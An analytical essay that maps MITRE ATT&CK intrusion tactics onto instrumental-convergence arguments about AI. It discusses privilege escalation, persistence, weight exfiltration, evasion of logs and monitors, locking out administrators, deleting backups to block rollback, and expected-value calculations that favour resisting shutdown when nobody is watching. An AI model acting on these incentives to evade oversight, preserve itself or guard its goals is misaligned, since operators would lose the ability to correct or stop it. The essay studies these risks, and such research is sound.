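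According to MITRE, stolen credentials let an intruder into systems, make the intruder harder to detect, and help in creating more accounts. In credential stuffing, an intruder tries passwords leaked from one website on unrelated accounts, which sometimes works because people use the same password for personal and work accounts. Other credentials give narrow access for a short time. A SAML token, a signed pass that lets a user into several services with a single login, lasts an hour by default, although an intruder who has stolen the signing certificate can forge tokens that last longer. Credential Access only partly matches resource acquisition because a credential is useful only for the access it gives, and someone else can revoke that access.

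Lateral Movement is the weakest match for resource acquisition. MITRE says intruders often have to pass through several systems and accounts to reach their target. The machines along the way therefore serve mainly as a route. A spy who controls four computers gains nothing from a fifth unless it leads to the files they want. Extortionists who want to encrypt all of a company's computers benefit from each extra machine, but only for that attack.

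### Privilege Escalation and the value of options

According to MITRE, intruders can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary account but need higher permissions to achieve their goals. The examples in MITRE's *Privilege Escalation* range from root, the account on Unix-like systems that can do nearly anything, to accounts that can perform one specific function. Only broad permissions match resource acquisition well, because they are useful for many different goals. A root account would help both a thief and a saboteur, while a clerk's account that can approve payments would help only the thief.

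Broad permissions also help an intruder acquire other resources. After someone logs in to a Windows computer, the system keeps their credentials in the memory of a process called LSASS. An intruder with administrator rights can read that memory and use the credentials to log in to other machines, which may hold those of more senior staff. On a Mac, an intruder with root access may be able to search memory for the keys to a user's stored passwords. Escalation therefore works like an investment, which is how Bostrom expects agents to treat resources.

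*The Veto Variable* (2026) calls this kind of power *optionality*, meaning a position from which more future goals remain attainable. On this view, an agent can seek optionality without wanting power, as long as it has a goal it has not yet achieved and a reason to avoid positions from which it could no longer achieve it. But options count only as far as some goal would use them, so an administrator account does not add optionality by opening hundreds of folders that nobody would want.

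Turner and colleagues also prove that, under conditions like those of their main theorem, an action that keeps more options open tends to lead to states with more power, as well as to be optimal. But as in the ten-store example, an intruder who might get caught while escalating does not meet those conditions.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds less support for Bostrom's list. Gallow asks how an agent with randomly chosen desires would choose, and finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards acquiring resources.

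Two of these biases conflict in Privilege Escalation. Administrator rights give the agent more choices later, but trying to get them is a gamble. If Gallow is right, the case for expecting an agent to escalate should be stronger where defences are poor. One objection is that Gallow's models lack actions that put the agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, which are the actions the argument for acquiring resources is about. That objection seems fair for resources, but it doesn't affect the conflict between having more options and leaving less to chance.

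The match is weakest on duration. Some organisations no longer grant administrator rights permanently. Under "just-in-time access", staff receive higher permissions for a particular task and then lose them, so an intruder who takes over such an account may find that those permissions have already expired. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* suggests requiring a person to approve each request for higher permissions. Administrator rights also don't transfer between organisations, so an account at one hospital gives no access to the next.

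Privilege Escalation is still a close match because it helps with nearly every goal that somebody could pursue inside the network. Being limited to that network is a serious restriction for a human intruder. It would be a smaller one for an AI agent that works entirely on one company's systems, since those systems are most of what the agent can affect. They may also include the settings that determine its own permissions.

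### Resource Hijacking

Resource Hijacking is the most literal match, though it isn't one of the five tactics. It covers intruders who use a victim's systems for demanding tasks of their own. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496 Resource Hijacking* lists several forms, including mining cryptocurrency, selling the victim's bandwidth and sending spam through the victim's cloud services. Miners perform the calculations that validate a currency's transactions, and the network pays them in new coins. This takes so much computing power that it is profitable mainly for people who don't pay for the electricity.

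The entry on computing power in MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024) includes APT41, a group that carries out attacks for espionage and profit, which installed a cryptocurrency-mining tool in a victim's systems. In a campaign called ShadowRay, intruders mined cryptocurrency on the graphics processors of machines they had taken over. Some mining programs look for rival miners on the same computer and shut them down. These attacks closely resemble the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into computers for their processing power and tries to get there before others.

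MITRE nevertheless files the technique under Impact, the tactic for damage and disruption, because heavy mining can slow a computer until it stops responding. But a tactic is supposed to be the intruder's reason for acting, and few miners want to disrupt anything. The slowdown is a side effect that may lead the owner to discover them.

Filing mining under Impact makes more sense given that miners break in to make money, so mining is the last step of their attack, and the catalogue has no later stage for spending the proceeds. As a result, an intruder who takes over a thousand computers to send phishing emails is engaged in Resource Development, while one who takes over the same computers to mine is engaged in Impact. Bostrom's argument treats money as a means to something else, so counting only Resource Development as resource acquisition would miss the clearest cases.

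### When do intruders stop?

Miners may take all the computing power they can get, but spies are often more selective. In 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the update. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who was leading the White House's response, put the number of known victims at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. If installations were close to 18,000, the known victims made up well under 1% of the customers whose networks the intruders could have entered.

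Each further break-in would have given another group of defenders a chance to find the backdoor, and a single discovery threatened the attackers' access to all the networks they had compromised. The operation ended in roughly this way. In December 2020 the security company FireEye traced an intrusion into its own network back to the update. After it published the finding, the US government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software.

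Fear of discovery may not fully explain the SolarWinds hackers' restraint. They probably had no interest in most of SolarWinds' customers, and spying on thousands of organisations at once would have taken an enormous staff. They also showed no restraint at the outset, when they let the backdoor spread to anyone who installed the update. Rahman and Williams' low counts for Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation are not decisive either, since they may reflect missed detections as much as restraint.

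Some techniques show intruders planning around the risk. In password spraying, an intruder tries one common password on many accounts, because repeated failures on one account would lock it.

A simple calculation shows how the risk of discovery creates a stopping point. Suppose that an intruder's present access is worth *V* to the mission, that one more gain would add *g*, and that the attempt carries a probability *p* of a discovery that ends everything. The attempt is worthwhile only if

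(1 − p)(V + g) > V, or equivalently g > pV / (1 − p).

At a 5% risk, the gain has to be worth more than about 1.1 if the intruder's access is worth 20, and more than about 5.3 if it is worth 100. The more an intruder already has, the more the next gain must be worth, and an intruder who has everything the mission needs should take nothing more.

The agent Bostrom describes faces no such threshold. If nobody can catch it, *p* is zero and any gain above zero is worth taking, even one that only helps it recount its 32 paperclips. In this calculation, only the defenders give an agent a reason to stop, and it would lose that reason if it came to believe nobody was watching.

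## Is persistence in a network the same as self-preservation?

Persistence means keeping access to a network, whereas self-preservation means keeping the agent itself in existence. When defenders catch a human intruder, they remove some software and a way into one network. The intruder is usually elsewhere, often in another country, and can try again the next day. An AI agent may not be able to try again if defenders find and delete it.

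### The argument and its exceptions

Omohundro's argument for acquiring resources has a counterpart for survival. A robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it should try to stop people from turning it off. His nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, though some listeners at the early talks shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence.

Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even if it had no fear of death, because it compares possible futures and wins no games in the one where it has been unplugged. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and a utility function that counts only chess gives it no reason not to kill. The robot would also toughen its body, store its data in several places and guard its computers against break-ins. Careful network owners take similar precautions, so in this respect the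 robot resembles the technicians defending a hospital's network more than the intruders trying to get past them.

The argument for self-preservation fails for some goals, and not only for Omohundro's "perverse" one of turning oneself off. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. The same agent needs to survive until the milk arrives, but not afterwards. An agent may not even need to survive until its goal is achieved if it can start a process that runs unattended, just as a person who has posted a letter doesn't have to be alive when it arrives.

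For software, the most important exception is copying. Bostrom points out that agents that can easily duplicate themselves or switch bodies need not care about any particular body or running copy. If they could also swap memories and skills, it might make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies, and an agent would then survive largely through the survival of its goals. Omohundro still expects each copy to protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. His reasoning seems right when the others are helpers that the agent has built or recruited, but it is weaker when they are exact duplicates, because these start with the same goal and destroying one loses only what it had learned since the copies diverged.

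Gallow challenges the reasoning behind the argument. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer one option as another, so in a single choice between living and dying, it is equally likely to choose either. Over a series of choices, such an agent is biased towards keeping later choices open, but Gallow uses a Russian roulette example to show that this is not a bias towards staying alive.

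In the example, the agent can stop and certainly live, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With a limit of four rounds, say, it has five plans: play no rounds, one, two, three or four. Four of these start with playing, so an agent equally likely to adopt each plan has an 80% chance of playing the first round. An intruder in a network faces a similar game. It can log out for good, which is safe but ends the mission, or stay, which keeps its options open and gives the defenders more time to find it.

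The example works because the safe choice is also the one that ends the game. Shutdown is different because it is certain to end the agent's choices. In that case, Gallow's bias and Turner and colleagues' theorem both favour staying on, other things being equal. This is still only a bias, and Gallow stresses that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. Only shutdown experiments can show how far existing systems behave this way.

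### Access, program and agent

MITRE's *Persistence* defines the tactic as keeping access to systems through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. Intruders often do this with a program that starts whenever the computer does, but they don't have to leave anything running. MITRE notes that an intruder who creates an extra account on the victim's systems may be able to return without any remote-access tool installed there.

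So at least three things can survive an attempt to throw an intruder out. The access is the ability to get in, the program is the software that the intruder has left behind, and the agent is whoever wants the result. Different events remove different ones:

| Event | Access | Program | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders delete the backdoor but miss the extra account | Survives | Lost | Survives |
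| Defenders unplug the machine from the network without cleaning it | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| Defenders find and remove everything | Lost | Lost | Survives |
| Police arrest the intruder and nobody finds the backdoor | Survives | Survives | Stopped |
| Defenders wipe a machine that holds the only copy of an AI agent | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Persistence covers the first two columns, and self-preservation covers the third. The two can conflict for a human intruder. A spy who keeps returning to a foothold gives investigators more chances to identify them, so a spy who cared most about staying out of prison might do better to abandon the access.

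Access can also persist after the group that gained it has lost interest, as when one criminal group breaks into a network and hands the access to another. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review by Google's incident-response business, reports that the median time between break-in and hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs its partner's preferred malware during the break-in. In 30% of ransomware cases, the gang got in through someone else's earlier intrusion.

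Whether persistence in a network amounts to self-preservation for an AI agent depends on where its model runs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query a language model while they run, to help them escape detection. Deleting the malware does not affect the model, which is on a server elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that directs an entire intrusion from its developer's data centre can lose every foothold in the victim's network and keep running.

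All three things coincide only if the agent runs on the machine it has entered and has no copy anywhere else. Its weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training that determine how it behaves, would have to be on that machine. In that case, a program that survives a restart keeps the agent itself going, and Persistence is self-preservation. Few office computers could run a large model, but the condition is easier to meet in a data centre full of AI chips.

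In an intermediate case, the weights are safe on a server, but the only record of the agent's instructions and actions is on the machine that the defenders wipe. Somebody can start the same model again, but it will have no information about the mission. If the agent got its goal from an instruction in that record, the new copy will not pursue it, and by Bostrom's standard the old agent has not survived. If the goal came from training, every copy has it, and the wipe only causes a delay. It may be hard to tell from outside where a given system's goal came from.

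### Whom is the agent avoiding?

An intruder who wants to stay in a network has to prevent removal. ATT&CK has had two tactics for this since 2026, when MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. To remove an intruder, defenders must notice something, understand it and act on it. Stealth mainly makes it harder for them to notice, while Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Defense Impairment* defines it, can interfere with all three steps.

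Stealth and Defense Impairment both have obvious counterparts in AI risk arguments. An AI agent's overseers are the people who check its conduct for the operator and can stop it, along with the monitoring systems they rely on. An agent that makes a forbidden action look routine to its overseers is doing something like Stealth. An agent that disables the monitoring, or the means of switching the agent off, is doing something like Defense Impairment. Omohundro's robot, which gets rid of the roboticist, goes further than MITRE's definition of Defense Impairment, which covers security tools but not the people who use them.

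If an agent has only hidden, the records still exist and a more careful reader may find the problem in them, but if it has tampered with the monitoring, the overseers can no longer rely on the records about anything else it did. Mandiant describes human intruders who clear system logs and disguise changes to files. Their victims often cannot tell what the intruders took, and may have to assume and disclose the worst. But a gap in the records can reveal the intruder, and Mandiant advises defenders to set an alarm for logs that stop unexpectedly.

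Persistence in a network differs from the self-preservation in AI risk arguments in who is being evaded. A spy who breaks into a foreign ministry's network hides from the ministry's technicians, who have never had authority over the spy. The agency that ordered the intrusion knows about it and can call it off. In the AI risk argument, the agent hides from its own operator, the one party entitled to stop it. A human spy would be doing the same by keeping a second foothold secret from the agency and using it after the agency had ended the mission.

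An analyst looking at a ministry's computers could not tell a spy who is loyal to their employer from one who is not. Both hide from the same technicians, perhaps with the same techniques, and the evidence of disloyalty is in what they tell their employer. For the same reason, the high counts for Defense Evasion in studies of real intruders are poor evidence that AI agents will resist oversight, since they record people hiding from their targets and don't measure whether those people obeyed their own side.

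The two kinds of hiding are hardest to separate when an AI agent works on its operator's own systems. The same technicians may protect the network and supervise the agent, and they may use a single log for both. Altering that log would be Defense Impairment in ATT&CK and an attack on oversight in AI risk arguments. A security tester hired by the company might hide from the same technicians, but someone at the company would know and have agreed to it.

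### When the stolen data are the agent

Exfiltration usually serves purposes unrelated to survival. A spy wants to read the stolen documents, and an extortionist wants to threaten to publish them.

MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS. Its *Exfiltration* tactic covers the theft of "AI artifacts", which would include a model's weights. The thief is an outsider who wants valuable intellectual property or material for later operations. A stolen copy of a model would survive even if the developer deleted the original, but this is not self-preservation, because the thief made the copy survive and the model did not.

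Exfiltration is self-preservation only if an agent copies out its own weights so that it can keep pursuing its goal. Human intruders can't do this because they can't copy themselves. Stealing a customer database doesn't make an agent safer unless it can sell the data and use the money to rent a computer to run on. It also isn't self-preservation if an agent copies out its weights only because its operator asked for a backup.

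Copying its weights also gives an agent only a limited escape. The operator can still switch off the original, so the copy helps the agent only if it counts the copy as a continuation of itself or as a reliable ally. The copied weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so the agent would also need computing power that its operator doesn't control, which requires resource acquisition. If the agent's goal was in the record of its task, it would have to send that record too.

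### How long do intruders stay?

If Persistence were useful for nearly every intrusion, as survival is supposed to be for nearly every goal, we would expect most intruders to stay for a long time. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Intrusions with a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, which its users plant on network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intruder they may have no record of how the intrusion began.

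*Nowhere, man* (2026), a review by the British security company Sophos of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, found a median dwell time of only three days. The median was two days among customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring and five among those that called for help after an incident. Sophos and Mandiant serve different customers, which probably explains part of the gap between their figures. Of the organisations in the Sophos cases, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and such firms are less likely to interest a foreign intelligence service.

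Some intrusions are over much sooner. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents. In the fastest cases, the intruders went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes, four times faster than the year before. The report also found that extortion by encrypting files had fallen by 15%, as more criminals went straight to theft and disruption. Sophos describes thieves who quietly enter a network, take what they want and leave without identifying themselves.

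Dwell time is an imperfect measure of how long intruders want to stay, because it ends when somebody finds out. A short stay can mean the intruder finished quickly or the defenders were good, and Sophos thinks both are happening. Extortionists also choose when to reveal themselves, because they have to contact the victim to collect a ransom. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the organisation learned of the attack from the attackers. In cases of data theft, Sophos found that data left the network about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection, so many thieves probably had what they came for by the time anyone noticed.

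How long intruders stay in a network varies with their motive. According to Kutscher, criminals in 2025 optimised for immediate impact and spies for extreme persistence. A thief who wants one database gains nothing by staying after copying it, while a spy with access to a ministry's email can learn something new each day the ministers write to each other. Mandiant's median stay for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities, was also 122 days, and they earn a salary for as long as the employer keeps them.

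In the extreme case of sabotage, an intruder who erases every disk in a network also erases any backdoor on those disks and probably loses access. A human saboteur no longer needs either. An AI agent running on one of the machines would also erase itself, and could have good reason to do so if the damage was all it wanted.

A rough calculation shows why the length of the mission matters so much. Suppose that an intruder without a lasting foothold has a 1% chance each day of losing access to a restart, a password change or some other interruption. Establishing a lasting foothold removes that danger, but carries a 5% chance that the defenders notice and end the mission at once. The chances of finishing are then:

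| Time the mission needs | Without a lasting foothold | With one |
|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes | 99.95% | 95% |
| 3 days | 97% | 95% |
| 14 days | 87% | 95% |
| 122 days | 29% | 95% |

On these numbers, Persistence is worth the risk only for missions longer than about five days. The percentages are invented, and a careful intruder might reduce the 5% a lot, but there will still be a break-even point as long as planting a foothold carries any risk.

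The same calculation applies to an AI agent that its operator might switch off. If there is a 1% chance of this each day, an agent with an hour's work to do has a 0.04% chance of losing its task to shutdown. By Omohundro's argument, it still has a slight reason to resist, but any attempt that carried a 5% risk of discovery would make failure more likely. An agent with a goal that takes a year has less than a 3% chance of running uninterrupted to the end, so the calculation heavily favours resisting, unless the agent also cares about obeying its operator. The calculation depends on the length of the goal rather than the assignment, so an agent that spends its days on hour-long tasks could still have a reason to avoid shutdown if training had given it a further goal that carries over from one task to the next.

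## Which subgoals and which tactics have no counterpart?

An agent whose goal outlasts its current task has a reason to protect that goal as well as itself. Omohundro argues that the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it enjoy checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The robot cares only about chess when it decides whether to allow the change, so it gives no weight to the pleasure it would later take in checkers. ATT&CK has no tactic for resisting changes to one's goals, and human intruders have little need of one.

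### When an agent would accept new goals

Omohundro allows for a few cases in which a system would let its goals change. A very poor system might accept payment to be modified to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system would give up some of its original goals rather than be destroyed, and a criminal one might agree to be "rehabilitated". In each case the system expects that refusing would serve its present goals even less well, which is the same reasoning as the chess robot's.

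Some of Bostrom's exceptions come from dealings with others. An agent that wants to be trusted might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify this. Ransomware gangs also need trust, because victims want to be sure they will get the decryption key if they pay. But a gang cannot let victims verify its goals, so it has to rely on its reputation. An agent may also have a reason to change its goals to please or annoy others who care what those goals are.

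Another exception is that an agent may delete part of its goal to save resources. Suppose that part covers a situation with a one-in-a-million chance of arising, and that applying it then would be worth 1,000 units to the agent. Its expected value is 0.001 units, so if storing it uses resources worth 0.01 units, the agent does better to delete it.

People are often relaxed about changes in what they value. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake later.

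### Why ATT&CK has no such tactic

Defenders in an ordinary break-in don't try to change the intruder's goals. A hospital's technicians can delete an extortionist's malware and lock the stolen accounts, but they can't make the extortionist stop wanting money. The police can make extortion less attractive, but the extortionist will still want money. ATT&CK mostly records what analysts have seen intruders do, so it would be odd for it to include a way for intruders to resist something that defenders never attempt.

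The closest human equivalent is probably a spy agency's vetting of its own hackers to keep them from changing sides. This vetting leaves no trace on the computers the hackers break into.

Defenders may have more influence over an AI intruder. If its task is given as text, other text it reads while working might change that task. A technician could leave a file on the network with instructions for any AI agent reading it to stop and report itself. An agent that ignored the file would be protecting its task from an outsider, as its operator would want. AI risk arguments concern an agent that also protects its goals from its operator.

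### Command and Control

The tactic closest to goal-content protection is Command and Control, which covers how intruders communicate with the machines they have compromised. MITRE lists many methods of keeping that link open. An intruder can hide orders in ordinary web traffic or post them on social media, and can set up a second channel in case the first one fails. The intruder can also use a USB stick to carry orders to a computer with no internet connection. Malware can look up the address of the current control server on a harmless-seeming web page, so the intruder can move the server without losing contact.

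Some of these methods protect the software's orders from interference. A domain generation algorithm lets the malware and its operator work out the same long list of possible web addresses, and the operator needs to register only a few of them. MITRE notes that this makes it harder for defenders to block the channel or take it over. Defenders who took it over might be able to give the software new orders, such as to delete itself.

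The intruder wants to stop certain people from changing what the software does so that the operator can keep changing it. A spy who has finished with one ministry's email can direct the same backdoor to look for something else. Goal-content protection would have the opposite effect, because an agent that succeeded in it would pursue its present goal whatever its operator later decided.

The difference matters once the software can make decisions of its own. Suppose that an AI agent inside a ministry's network stops communicating with the agency that sent it:

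| Why the agent went silent | What it is to the agency | Which subgoal it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agency ordered silence to avoid detection | A working tool | None |
| The ministry's technicians blocked the channel | A lost tool | None |
| The agent crashed | A failed tool | None |
| The agent cut the link so that nobody could switch it off | A failed tool | Self-preservation |
| The agent cut the link so that nobody could change its goal | A failed tool | Goal-content protection |

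The technicians would see the same lack of traffic in every row. The agency would know whether it had ordered the silence, but it might not be able to tell the other four cases apart until the agent did something else. MITRE also describes one-way channels that carry orders and return nothing, and with those the agency would not notice the silence at first.

### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

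Some philosophers doubt that goal-content protection belongs on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. But they deny that an agent which drops the goal violates means-rationality, the requirement to take suitable means to one's ends. Bostrom's thesis relies on this standard because it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. Whether those ends are good is a matter of ends-rationality.

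One example from Southan and colleagues is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. They conclude that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

On a common philosophical view of means-rationality, it is incoherent to intend an end, believe that a certain step is necessary for it and not intend that step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on the wide-scope view, a person can resolve the incoherence by intending the step, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Critics object that these responses are not equally rational. If dropping the end is always an acceptable response, however, it is hard to see how means-rationality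 alone could forbid it.

A critic quoted in the discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, objects with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. According to the critic, Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that without the button there won't be one.

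Southan and colleagues discuss this as the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to make sure now that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They argue that if an agent abandons a goal, any resulting failure comes after it has stopped having the goal, so it never fails at a goal it still has. The critic answers that means-irrationality is not taking a necessary step, whether or not a failure follows. That seems right about Marian, who has a goal and an easy way to secure it. The exception for goals looks like it was added to save the argument.

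### Whose goal counts tomorrow?

Much of the disagreement is about how an agent values future states. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present value function, and V_t its value function at time t. One agent might maximise the sum of V₀(s_t) over all future times, which means judging every future state by its present goal. Another might maximise the sum of V_t(s_t), judging each state by the goal it will have at that time.

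A commenter named Petr describes a paperclip maker with two possible actions. Both produce 10 paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. The table extends this example to a second day and adds a third plan, in which the agent adopts the goal of doing nothing and values each idle day at 1,000:

| Plan | Scored by today's goal | Scored by each day's own goal | First day only |
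|---|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Switch to cakes overnight | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Switch to idleness overnight | 10 | 1,010 | 10 |

An agent of the first kind protects its goal. An agent that looks only one day ahead doesn't care either way, though Petr notes that planning a second step would normally make it care. The agent in the middle column would switch to idleness at once. Another commenter finds every way of formalising an agent without self-preserving goals strange, and gives this one as an example.

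Rhys Southan replied in the same discussion that the argument doesn't depend on any of these scoring rules. The argument is only that an agent that gave up its goal would not be irrational, not that any agent will do so. But the comparison with intruders depends on what agents will do. Even if nothing obliges an agent to keep its goal, agents will keep their goals if training tends to produce agents that judge the future by their present goals.

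One of the commenters expects training to do this, partly because people are roughly like that and partly because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that are not. Southan calls this plausible but notes that it is narrower than Bostrom's claim, which is meant to cover any superintelligence, however alien. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but this is also less than Bostrom's argument needs.

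An agent may also have more than one goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its final goals taken together. The same applies to protecting a goal. If Marian were a robot that wanted a blue wall and also wanted to follow its owner's wishes, it would have a reason to give up the first goal if its owner now preferred green.

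Designers can try to build such an agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out conditions for goals that give an agent no incentive to preserve them. It treats the opposite fault, an agent that wants to change its own goal, as a separate problem, and tests for it by capping the value of the future after a change at what it would have been without the change. If the cap alters which actions are best, the goal encourages tampering. In the table's middle column, the cap would lower the value of idleness from 1,010 to 20, level with the other plans, so the scoring in that column gives an agent an incentive to tamper.

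### Learning about a target

Bostrom's idea of cognitive enhancement includes gaining useful information as well as reasoning better. Two of ATT&CK's tactics are about information. Reconnaissance happens mostly before a break-in, when intruders study an organisation's staff and computers, partly to decide what to go after once they are inside. Discovery happens inside the network. MITRE says intruders use it to find out what they can control and how that might help with their current objective.

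Bostrom measures the value of information by comparing the result an agent can expect with it to the result it can expect without it. In the network with ten data stores, an intruder who doesn't know where the wanted data are should escalate, and succeeds 63% of the time. An intruder who finds out first will use the ordinary account in the two cases where it is enough and escalate in the seven where it isn't. That works 69% of the time (0.2 × 100% plus 0.7 × 70%), so finding out is worth six percentage points.

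All of the gain from looking around comes from the two open stores. If the data are in one of the other seven, the intruder would have escalated anyway, so the information changes no decision and has no value. In the standard models information is never harmful, but those models assume that looking has no downside. If looking around carried more than about a 9% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, it would be better not to look.

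Both tactics match the part of the subgoal that is about knowing more, and they match it well while the mission lasts. But a map of one hospital's network is little use for breaking into the next, and it doesn't make the intruder any better at thinking. Omohundro's version of the drive is an even weaker match, because he expects systems to model their own operation in order to improve it, and an intruder who runs Discovery is modelling somebody else's computers.

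Bostrom doesn't expect agents to improve their minds without limit either. A person with inconsistent probability estimates can lose money to a bookmaker who offers the right set of bets, but someone who never bets loses little by being inconsistent. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an intruder who has found the right database has little further use for Discovery. Bostrom thinks the case for cognitive improvement is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it liked, and an intruder in a hospital's network has no comparable prospect.

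### Developing capabilities

The closest match to self-improvement in ATT&CK is a technique under Resource Development. MITRE's *Develop Capabilities* (2020) describes it as building tools in-house instead of buying, downloading or stealing them. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, wrote its own toolkit for sending deceptive emails. In a campaign against Mexico's government, the intruder gave a language model a prewritten document with techniques to use under certain conditions. The document made the model more useful to the intruder, but the model had no part in the decision to improve it.

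The closest example to cognitive enhancement is ordinary education. Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to China, has hosted and attended formal training on foreign-made equipment, including Cisco Network Academy courses. People who understand Cisco's routers can use that knowledge in any network that has them, and they keep it after the mission ends. The training improves the agent itself, though this is far from a system rewriting its own reasoning. The catalogue may also miss many such cases, since MITRE says that much of this activity takes place where the target cannot see it.

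Building tools is a better match for technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways of getting what one wants. Bostrom says that an agent has to weigh the benefits of a better technology against the resources and effort needed to obtain it, learn it and combine it with the technology already in use. He also says that a technology's value depends on who is judging it, and gives the example of the Luddite weavers, who had good reason to oppose mechanical looms that made cloth more cheaply.

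Intruders seem to take the drawbacks of developing their own tools seriously. Few of the campaigns that Hagen examined began with a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and Discovery often relies on tools that come with the operating system. Analysts can also work out who wrote a home-made tool by comparing its code, and the traces left by the programmer's software, with those of other tools. An intruder may therefore prefer a worse tool that thousands of other people also use. The superintelligence Bostrom has in mind when he predicts spacecraft that copy themselves has no rivals, so it would not have to worry about being recognised.

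### Acting, collecting and doing damage

MITRE's *Execution* notes that intruders often combine this tactic with techniques from all the others, for example by running a script that lists the other machines on a network. Execution matches no convergent subgoal because it is how an intruder does things, and every agent has to act to achieve anything. Moving the pieces, for example, would not count as one of the chess robot's drives.

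Execution is worth recording when the intruder is human, because outsiders are not supposed to run code on a hospital's computers. But AI coding assistants run code routinely as part of their job, so treating Execution as a sign of power-seeking would flag all of them.

Collection and Impact have no counterpart for a different reason. They are usually the purpose of the attack. MITRE defines Collection as gathering data "of interest to their goal", so what counts as Collection depends on the intruder's existing goal. In its catalogue for mobile phones, MITRE describes Impact as covering mission objectives that don't fit another category such as Collection. Few agents with other goals would want a particular politician's medical records or a wiped disk.

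The last step in ATT&CK can be the mission's purpose and still be a means to something else, as with cryptocurrency mining. MITRE calls financial theft the ultimate objective of several kinds of campaign, but extortionists presumably want the money for something, and a government values a ministry's stolen emails because they help it negotiate.

Impact also contains techniques that serve other steps of an attack. Flooding a website with traffic can distract its defenders, and defacing a page can be a step toward infecting its visitors. An extortionist may delete a company's backups because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay.

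A few of these techniques would serve a different purpose if an AI agent used them on its own operator's systems. Intruders normally use Account Access Removal, which locks legitimate users out, to put pressure on a victim. An agent that locked out its administrators would be keeping out the people who could switch it off. Deleting backups could have a similar use, since an operator who dislikes what an agent has become might want to restore an earlier version. If the agent deleted that version to prevent this, the action would fall under Inhibit System Recovery in ATT&CK and under goal-content integrity in Bostrom's list of subgoals.

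## What changes when the tactics are part of an assigned mission?

The same ATT&CK technique, such as deleting backups, can work against a target or against an agent's own operator. ATT&CK mostly records techniques used against targets, while AI risk arguments are about agents acting against their operators, so it matters who ordered the step.

Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network, with orders to get in, stay for three months, avoid notice and copy the ministry's email. The agent will do much of what Omohundro expects of the chess robot. It will gather passwords and permissions, prepare for attempts to remove it and hide what it is doing. But the agency ordered all this, so we learn very little from its behaviour about what the agent would do on its own. If the agent obeys, it holds the passwords on the agency's behalf, and the power it gains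 belongs to the state.

The ministry loses its email whether or not the agent is following orders, but it has more ways to respond if the agent is. Its government can threaten the state behind the intrusion or negotiate with it, and neither does much good if the agent has stopped taking that state's orders.

### Assigned and unassigned steps

An assigned step is one that the operator ordered or plainly included in the task. Any step may work against the target, against the operator or against a third party with no part in the mission. This gives six combinations:

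| | Against the target | Against a third party | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assigned** | The agency orders the agent to steal a ministry clerk's password | The agency tells the agent to route its traffic through strangers' home routers | The agency has the agent attack its own network, as an exercise |
| **Unassigned** | The agent has orders only to copy email, but also wipes the ministry's backups | An agent taking a test breaks into a real company that has nothing to do with its assignment | The agent keeps a foothold secret from the agency and uses it after the mission ends |

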